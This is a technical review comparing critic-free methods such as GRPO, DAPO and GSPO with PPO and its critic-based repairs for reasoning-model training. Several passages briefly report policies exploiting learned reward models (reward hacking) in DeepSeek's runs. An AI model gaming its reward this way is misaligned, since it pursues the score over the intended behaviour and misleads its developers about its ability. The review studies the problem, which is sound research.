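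$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The number of tokens in response $i$ is $|y_i|$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. The term $d_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. It equals $u-\log u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for token $t$ of response $i$. This estimate is never negative, whereas PPO's penalty on a single token can be.

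GRPO keeps PPO's sampling, probability ratio and clipping, but replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this average suits reward models, because they are also trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

Suppose a group of four responses earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. RLOO gives the correct response 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Other groups of four give:

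| Rewards | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO includes a response's own reward in the group mean, so in a group of four its advantages are three quarters of RLOO's before it divides them by the standard deviation. Including the reward only shrinks the average gradient. The division matters more because it gives rare outcomes more weight. One correct response among 64 has an advantage of 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO.

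When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for the task. In GRPO, only the KL term then changes the weights, by pulling the policy toward the reference model. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 81% of groups of four contain no correct solution, compared with about 4% of groups of 64.

A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even meaningless differences between its scores. If four wrong answers score 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

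GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct response begins with an error and later fixes it, GRPO reinforces the error as strongly as the correction. Only other samples in which the same error leads to failure can counteract this. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that avoids the problem by using a reward model to score each reasoning step. It normalizes the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it.

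### What DeepSeekMath tested

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampling 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning data didn't cover.

Training made majority votes over several samples more accurate, but it did not increase the share of problems with at least one correct answer among those samples. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce and did not improve its underlying ability.

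The paper's experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on correct responses and ignores wrong ones. Rejection sampling fine-tuning worked better when it sampled from the current policy than when it sampled once from the starting model. GRPO did better than both versions, and did best with a score for each step. These results support using fresh samples, learning from wrong responses and scoring each step, but none of the runs used a critic, so they don't show how GRPO compares with PPO.

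The GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on automatic checks of the answers. The comparison with PPO came later, in *DeepSeek-R1*, where PPO nearly matched GRPO when $\lambda$ was set to 1. Later accounts often credit *DeepSeekMath* with more than it showed. *What Broke & Why*, for example, says that DeepSeek introduced GRPO for verifiable rewards and showed that removing the critic did not reduce performance.

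### The price in rollouts

Let $g$ be the time to generate a response and $b$ the time to update one network on it. PPO needs roughly $g+2b$ per training response, because it updates both the policy and the critic. ReMax needs $2g+b$, so it is faster only if generating a response takes less time than an update. That was clearly true in the experiments with 512-token responses, but it may not be true for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens. RLOO and GRPO need only $g+b$, because they train on every response they sample.

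GRPO therefore uses less compute per response than PPO, but it needs more responses per prompt. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, so 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts. If GRPO uses groups of 64, the same number of responses covers only 16 prompts, and covering all 1,024 would require generating 64 times as many.

Much smaller groups are enough for a good baseline. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the RLOO advantage has variance

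$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k-1}\right),$$

where the second term comes from estimating the baseline. A group of two doubles the variance compared with knowing the expected reward exactly. A group of four adds 33%, a group of 16 adds 7%, and a group of 64 adds less than 2%. Beyond about 16 responses, the main benefit of a larger group is a better chance that hard problems produce at least one success.

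A critic can reduce the number of these rollouts. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a method that trains the critic and freezes it before reinforcement learning starts. The method required fewer generated responses than ReMax or GRPO and trained faster. It used 27.5 GB per GPU, compared with 41.4 GB for standard PPO. Estimating credit for each step from samples alone takes much more computation. VinePPO, for example, needs about 90 continuations for a ten-step solution.

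Li and colleagues based their case on fast rollouts and a predictable environment. An agent that has to run software or wait for web pages may have neither, so 16 attempts at one task can take a long time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that methods without a critic dominate current practice, but they also cited researchers who argue that critics help when a task takes many steps.

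## How GRPO became the default for reasoning models

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, but most laboratories adopted it only after January 2025, when the company released DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The algorithm had changed little by then, but laboratories were now training models on problems whose answers a program can check. On such problems, a critic, which GRPO does not use, takes up a larger share of the training resources and is harder to train.

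### What verifiable rewards changed

A program that checks answers takes up no accelerator memory, so replacing a learned reward model with one makes the critic a larger share of the total. If the networks are equal in size, adding a critic raises their memory use by 80% with a learned reward model and doubles it with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Training with a verifiable reward also no longer includes a reward model, which OpenAI had used to initialize the critic. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) still initialized the critic from a reward model when it trained Tülu 3 with PPO and verifiable rewards in November 2024.

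Checks also make large groups easier to score. When the reward is 1 or 0, a group's average is the share of attempts that succeeded, which is what a critic would have to predict from the prompt. DeepSeek still found the checks slow to run, so it overlapped them with other phases of training. But the checks test for a right answer, whereas human preferences are subjective, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains.

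The third reason is the length of the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that predicting the final reward from a partial response gets harder as responses grow, because a model that reflects on its work may later revise or contradict what it has written. This makes a critic hard to train but not impossible, because the critic only has to predict the average outcome over all the ways the response might continue.

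Reinforcement learning, which took negligible compute next to pretraining for InstructGPT, had also come to require more. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. At that scale, a second large network is a major expense.

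### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone, skipping supervised fine-tuning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

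Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. Responses grew much longer without any reward for length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length jumped. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement.

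R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with GRPO:

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | GRPO on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 73.2 |
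| Dev3 | fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | GRPO on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8% | 92.3 |

In the last stage, DeepSeek also used GRPO to train on scores from learned reward models, so its use was not limited to verifiable rewards. DeepSeek added those scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust enough to tolerate a less reliable reward. The jump on ArenaHard probably overstates the gain in chat quality, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 judged using ArenaHard's prompt format.

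### DeepSeek's comparison with PPO

The first version of the R1 report, from January 2025, did not compare GRPO with PPO. DeepSeek published the comparison in September, in a section of the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Laboratories that switched to GRPO in the spring therefore did so without seeing DeepSeek's evidence against PPO.

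DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO mostly showed that GRPO was more convenient. PPO nearly matched GRPO when $\lambda$ was set to 1, but DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because it needed neither the tuning of $\lambda$ nor a separate critic network. The test used a 16-billion-parameter model. In DeepSeek's early work on R1, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed to improve on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how critics perform on very long chains of reasoning, where DeepSeek doubted their usefulness.

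Setting $\lambda$ to 1 isn't always safe either. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports PPO runs on tiny training sets of four or eight problems. With $\lambda$ below 1, two distilled versions of R1 trained stably and gave much shorter answers within about 40 steps. With $\lambda=1$, training on four olympiad problems was unstable, and training on four easier ones took far more steps to shorten the answers. The runs used different problems, so $\lambda$ may not explain the whole difference. Still, a user who copied either setting without testing it could have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

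### The base model, the reward and the optimizer

R1's success made GRPO famous, but DeepSeek's other results suggest that the optimizer was not the main cause. As Lambert notes, DeepSeek had already used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model as R1-Zero:

| Model | Base model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 39.2% |
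| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | long reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | long reinforcement learning on math, code and science | 47.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | supervised fine-tuning on R1's samples | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Qwen2-Math-7B | about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 22.3% |

The first two models share a base model and an optimizer but differ in the reward, the prompts and the amount of training, and R1-Zero solved twice as many problems as the other model. The next two models share a smaller base model. Training it to imitate R1's responses beat reinforcement learning by 26 points, which suggests that a small model gains more from a strong model to learn from than from a change of policy gradient method.

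The base model may also have learned to reason from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it trained on included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out learning from a reasoning model's answers, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Accuracy reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so reinforcement learning itself did improve the model. Qwen2-Math-7B specialized in mathematics, which may be why it improved when DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model had not.

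Testing the optimizer directly would require training DeepSeek-V3-Base with PPO, using the same prompts, reward and amount of compute as R1-Zero. DeepSeek has not published such a run.

### The laboratories that followed

In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), the researcher Lewis Tunstall says that R1 had "kick-started a revolution". Others were applying its methods to existing models and to fields beyond mathematics and code. DeepSeek had released the model's weights and described how it was trained, much as OpenAI's papers had once described PPO.

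Alibaba's Qwen team adopted GRPO earlier than most, using it for Qwen2.5-Math in 2024 and again for Qwen3 in 2025. *MiMo* (2025) describes how the phone maker Xiaomi trained its first reasoning model with a modified GRPO. The French company Mistral also used a modified GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025. Both companies dropped the KL penalty.

Ai2 went from PPO to GRPO in stages. In February 2025, it retrained the last stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO and got better results, though it also tuned other settings. It had trained the smaller OLMo 2 models with PPO but used GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter one. The change of optimizer mattered little to that model's overall quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that DPO raised the model's average on five held-out tests from 39.3 to 43.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 44.9.

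Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. It also trained without a critic, but not with GRPO. Each round of its training, a variant of a method called mirror descent, treats the current policy $\pi_i$ as the reference model. The best policy for that round satisfies the equation from which DPO starts, $r=\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_i)+\tau\log Z$, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. Moonshot replaced the unknown $\tau\log Z$ with the group's average reward $\bar r$ and minimized the squared error

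$$\Big(r-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_i}\Big)^2.$$

Apart from a constant factor, each update then follows

$$(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_i}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the policy gradient with a group baseline. The second pulls the policy back toward its state at the start of the round, serving the same purpose as PPO's clip.

Moonshot's objection to critics goes further than DeepSeek's because it applies even to a perfectly accurate critic. Moonshot argues that such a critic penalizes a wrong step even if the model later recovers from it, and that long reasoning requires practice at recovering. But the critic would also reward the step that corrects the mistake, because that step raises the chance of success. The objection is then only that a model that rarely makes mistakes gets little practice at correcting them.

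### What the software offers

TRL now puts GRPO first and labels PPO experimental, but other libraries kept PPO more prominent. In 2025, verl, from ByteDance, and OpenRLHF each ran both algorithms through a single program that still had "ppo" in its name, and both used a critic with GAE unless the user selected another way to compute the advantages. Slime, the framework behind the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai, used GRPO by default, with PPO as an option. ChatLearn's *End-to-End GRPO Training Tutorial with FSDP* shows newcomers how to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on one machine with eight GPUs.

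PPO's code survived in most libraries, partly because GRPO needs nearly all of it, but GRPO can run differently from one library to another. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out that verl can split a batch into several parts and update the policy after each, whereas TRL can only reuse the whole batch. So when training makes only one pass over each batch, clipping can take effect in verl but never in TRL.

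### Length and difficulty

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token of the longer answer is pushed down only a tenth as hard, so training discourages long wrong answers too weakly. Among correct answers, the shorter ones get a stronger push per token. Wrong answers therefore tend to grow longer, which may explain some of the lengthening that people took for deeper reasoning.

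GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very hard and very easy questions more weight. Without the division, the average absolute advantage is 0.5 in a group with half its answers correct and 0.12 in a group with one correct answer in 16. With it, the averages are 1.0 and 0.48, so the ratio between them falls from 4.3 to 2.1.

Dr. GRPO, which researchers in Singapore proposed in March 2025, removes GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards, and scales all losses by the same constant. Many other methods average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which also weights tokens equally regardless of response length. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) reports that this keeps response lengths healthier, because GRPO's original per-response average fails to penalize poor long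 responses.

Neither repair changes PPO's clip or ratio. Averaging over tokens restores PPO's original approach, since Schulman and colleagues defined the clipped loss as an average over time steps. Whether to remove the division by the standard deviation is less clear, because a trainer may want hard questions to count for more.

### Wasted groups and a narrow clip

DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they provide no training signal. It then samples more questions until the batch is full. If the policy solves each question 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and filling the batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts. Xiaomi's developers found that this sampling became less efficient as their policy improved, because it solved more questions on every attempt, and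 they changed how they reused easy questions.

This changes PPO's sampling step. A critic would make the change less necessary, since it supplies a baseline even for a single response. But a critic wouldn't help much on the hardest questions. If it correctly predicts a 5% chance of success, a failure has an advantage of only −0.05.

DAPO also raises the clip's upper limit from the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further direct push once it reaches 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. This holds back the rare tokens through which a policy might find a new approach, and responses become less varied. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it could eliminate rare tokens altogether. If a token's probability stopped exactly at the upper limit in each batch, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches with the old limit, 16 with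 the new one, and two with the $\varepsilon$ of 10 that DeepSeek used for R1.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) lists the other changes in DAPO as averaging over tokens and removing the KL penalty. In preference training, the penalty was meant to keep the policy where the reward model was reliable and to preserve the starting model's abilities. The reliability of a program that checks answers does not depend on how far the policy has moved, and a policy has to move far from the starting model to learn to reason at length. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

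The second purpose still applies. JetBrains trained a coding model without a KL penalty, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the version without extended reasoning gave harmful responses to 23.1% of test requests after reinforcement learning, up from 8.4% before. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 29.9% to 41.7%. JetBrains did not test whether a penalty would have preserved the model's refusals.

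DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, raising the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. The last change, discarding groups that provide no training signal, raised it from 42% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model in about twice as many steps. The order of the additions affects how much each seems to contribute, but the total gain is large and required no critic. ByteDance also explored the opposite approach with VAPO, which keeps the critic and repairs it.

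### Unstable ratios for single tokens

PPO and GRPO compute a separate probability ratio for every token. These ratios are especially noisy in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small update can change which subnetworks process a token, and this can change the token's probability abruptly. Qwen found that GRPO could collapse irreversibly in long runs. On mixture-of-experts models, it converged properly only with a workaround that recorded which subnetworks had processed each token and forced the same choice during training. This workaround required extra memory and communication.

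Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the team published in July 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

The response's ratio is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9, the response has a ratio of about 1.01, so the token at 1.5 has little effect. Without the exponent, small changes would compound. If each token in a 1,000-token response became 0.1% more likely, the ratio would be 2.7 instead of 1.001.

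GSPO changes PPO's probability ratio and clips entire responses instead of individual tokens. In Qwen's experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO did better than GRPO with the same training compute, without needing the workaround that GRPO used. It did so while clipping about 100 times as many tokens, which Qwen takes as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. But GSPO removes all of a response's tokens at once when it clips, so the two token counts don't measure quite the same thing.

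Part of the noise comes from the software. Laboratories usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on a model for coding and agent tasks, describes runs that degraded drastically after a few steps because one operation in the model didn't always return the same result. A slower but deterministic version fixed the problem. Z.ai and JetBrains both kept the token ratios and added IcePop, a filter that ignores any token whose probabilities in the two programs differ too much. GLM-5 keeps a token if the ratio of those probabilities is between 0.5 and 2, while JetBrains's Mellum 2 allows 0.5 to 5.

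### Rare tokens that the clip discards

MiniMax, a Chinese company, found a related problem while training its M1 model in 2025. Words such as "however" and "wait", with which a model turns back to check its work, are rare at first. After the first update on a batch, their ratios often exceeded the limit, and the clip removed them from all the remaining updates. MiniMax's remedy, CISPO, limits the weight of a token without removing its gradient:

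$$L^{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. For a token with an advantage of 0.7 and a ratio of 1.35, PPO's loss with a limit of 1.2 has no gradient. CISPO still raises the token's probability, with a weight of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The price is that nothing in the loss stops the token from moving further.

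CISPO replaces the clipped loss with REINFORCE, using a group baseline and a capped correction for samples from an older policy. It therefore no longer counts as PPO, even under a loose definition.

Çağatan and colleagues replaced the clip with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

When the advantage is positive, the penalized objective is highest at $\rho_t=1+\varepsilon$, so training pulls a token's probability ratio back if it goes past that point. The researchers trained 80 models with up to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable when they used each batch about eight times, and most runs collapsed at 16 uses. The penalty allowed more reuse and gave about the same accuracy. The two losses are equivalent with a single update per batch, so the choice between them matters only to trainers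 who reuse their samples.

| Fault | Repair | Part of PPO that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length and difficulty bias | Dr. GRPO | averaging of the loss, scaling of advantages |
| Groups without a signal | DAPO | sampling |
| Rare tokens can't grow | DAPO | upper limit of the clip |
| Noisy token ratios | GSPO | probability ratio |
| Rare tokens lose their gradient | CISPO | clipped loss |

### How much plain GRPO remains

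Recent model reports still name GRPO as their starting point, but the recipes differ from the original and from one another:

| | *DeepSeekMath* | *Olmo 3* | *GLM-5*, reasoning | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | group average | group average | group average | average of the other responses |
| Division by standard deviation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Loss averaged over | each response | all tokens | each response | all tokens |
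| Higher upper clip limit | no | yes | yes | yes |
| KL penalty | yes | no | no | no |
| Correction for mismatched software | no | yes | yes | yes |

Mellum 2 uses the baseline from RLOO. Z.ai trained GLM-5's reasoning entirely on fresh samples, so the clip in its formula had little effect. For agent tasks, Z.ai simplified the method further and used only the reward minus the group average. The last stage, which transfers skills from earlier versions of the model, was GRPO in little more than name, because Z.ai set the group size to 1 and computed each token's advantage from the difference between the old and new models' probabilities. Lambert describes similar transfers as typical of 2026, when laboratories began to train several specialist models and merge them into one.

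The default among released models is a method without a critic that compares responses to the same prompt, but not plain GRPO specifically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to be counted. The evidence from training software supports GRPO as the default in TRL and slime but is less clear in verl and OpenRLHF, where PPO remained the preset in 2025.

Research papers stay closest to the original GRPO. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) keeps both the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and changes only the averaging. *LambdaPO* (2026) introduces a new way to compute advantages and compares it only with GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the new method raises the average score from 75.4 to 76.5. Such a comparison isolates one component, but it doesn't show whether a critic would have done better.

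Yang and colleagues found that nearly all current methods wait for the final reward and that few researchers have explored bootstrapping. The largest exceptions are in agent tasks with many steps, where developers began using PPO again, including Z.ai for its later GLM-5.2.

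## Making the critic work on long responses

DeepSeek and others took PPO's failures on reasoning tasks as a sign that critics don't suit long responses. In March 2025, while other laboratories were switching to GRPO, researchers at ByteDance argued that developers had instead trained their critics badly, with settings carried over from work on robots, games and short chat answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the failure to two common settings and changed only those.

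### Two faults in the usual critic

Yuan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that they were higher for tokens earlier in the response.

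They blamed the practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model trains only on finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as a response gets longer, even if the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. GAE, which turns the critic's predictions into advantages, credits each rise to the latest token. Suppose the predictions rise by 1 over 1,000 tokens for this reason alone. Each token then gets 0.001 of undeserved credit. With $\lambda=0.95$, these errors add up to inflate advantages by about 0.02 for most of the response and by less near its end.

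Yuan and colleagues concluded that the policy learns to favor early tokens and so writes shorter responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bonus shared by every possible token at a position would cancel out on average, as a baseline does. The shortening probably comes from tokens that make a response look more complete, such as an early move to the final answer.

The second fault is that most implementations also use $\lambda$ in the critic's own training target. If the only reward $R$ arrives $n$ tokens later, the target for the critic's prediction at position $t$ is

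$$\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}V_{t+l}.$$

The final reward has the same weight in the critic's target as in the advantages. With $\lambda=0.95$, that weight is only $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ at 100 tokens from the end of the response. The critic's own later predictions make up the other 99.4% of the target, so a poor critic trains mostly on its own errors. Increasing $\lambda$ to 0.99 raises the reward's weight to 37% at 100 tokens from the end, but it is still only 0.004% at 1,000.

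Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) corrects both faults. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy stays frozen while the critic learns to predict the final rewards of its responses. The critic then keeps $\lambda=1$ throughout training, so every prediction moves directly toward the observed reward. The policy's advantages use a separate, lower $\lambda$ to limit noise. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the results on AIME were:

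| Method | Critic's $\lambda$ | Policy's $\lambda$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, is between PPO with the shorter context and VC-PPO with the longer one. VC-PPO also clearly beat GRPO only on the kind of problem that made up most of the training data. VC-PPO and GRPO were nearly tied on graduate-level science questions (48.8% to 49.4%) and programming problems (12.8% to 12.6%).

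Accuracy also depended on the amount of critic pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspected that 150 steps had overfitted the critic.

### How far to rely on the predictions

In VC-PPO, the policy did better when its advantages relied partly on the critic's later predictions. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. The team used PPO with $\lambda=1$, no KL penalty and a reward of 1 or 0. With $\lambda=0.95$, the reward rose slowly and response lengths became unstable.

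The two groups may disagree because their critics differed. Hu and colleagues initialized theirs from the pretrained language model with a random output layer. This avoids the reward model's bias, but the critic's early predictions are too unreliable to bootstrap from. They also sampled 64 responses per prompt, which left less noise for a lower $\lambda$ to remove.

Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model DeepSeek had trained with GRPO from the same base. It also led by about half a point on MATH-500 and on graduate-level science questions. They emphasize that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But the number of steps is a poor measure of compute, because each of their steps used 8,192 responses, and the two groups trained on different data.

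*Open-Reasoner-Zero* shows that PPO can train a reasoning model without elaborate fixes, but it is much weaker evidence that the critic was useful. At $\lambda=1$ the critic supplies only a baseline, and the average reward of the 64 responses to each prompt would have been an accurate baseline without any extra sampling.

ByteDance continued with bootstrapping. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept VC-PPO's two repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length of the response. GAE's weights on successive errors add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. Setting this sum to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $\ell$ gives

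$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\ell}.$$

With the chosen value of $\alpha=0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. A token's advantage then depends mainly on the next 5% of the response, whatever the response's length. If $\lambda$ were fixed at 0.95, the advantage would depend mainly on about the next 20 tokens, even in a long response.

Under this formula, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is only about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is two billionths when $\alpha=0.05$. The policy still learns how to begin a response almost entirely from the critic's estimates, so the method depends on pretraining the critic and training it on final rewards.

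*VAPO* reports 60.4% on AIME 2024 with the same Qwen base model, compared with 50% for DAPO, ByteDance's improved version of GRPO, and 47% for DeepSeek's GRPO run. Three runs all peaked between 60% and 61%. The researchers also removed each of their seven changes to PPO in turn:

| Change removed | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Critic pretraining | 11% |
| Separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33% |
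| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Higher upper limit for the clip | 46% |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 53% |
| Extra next-token loss on correct responses | 54% |
| 16 responses per prompt in place of one | 55% |

The three changes to the critic and its advantages matter most. But the gap between VAPO and DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's value, because VAPO also has an extra loss on correct responses that DAPO lacks. Both methods use the higher clip limit and average over tokens. Without the extra loss, VAPO leads by only four points, or about one problem on a test of 30.

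### Critics smaller than the policy

A well-trained critic still takes up memory. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested whether a pretrained policy needs a critic as large as itself. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single critic with 1.7 billion parameters failed, but one with 4 billion worked.

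Averaging the predictions of two small critics hardly helped at first. Both started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then divided the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both saw every prompt but learned from different responses. Their predictions diverged enough for averaging to help, and two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the two critics together need about 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for a critic as large as the policy. Measured peak memory for the whole training system fell by about 20%.

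The method, AsyPPO, beat GRPO by about three points on average with the 14-billion-parameter policy. Part of this lead may come from two changes to the policy's loss. AsyPPO ignores the advantages of the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the grounds that there is little left to learn from them. It also gives no bonus for varied output on the 20% where they disagree most. In separate tests, these two changes improved accuracy by about six and seven points. The evidence that small critics save resources is convincing, but the lead over GRPO doesn't show how good their predictions were. The tests also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so they don't cover the longest reasoning.

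### Predictions that barely change

Training the critic on final rewards removes the bias from bootstrapping but has the drawback of giving every token in a response the same target. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from points within a response to estimate the chance of success at each. The chance often jumped from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's prediction barely changed. Kazemnejad and colleagues had similarly found that a critic could separate easy problems from hard ones but had little ability to rank the possible next steps.

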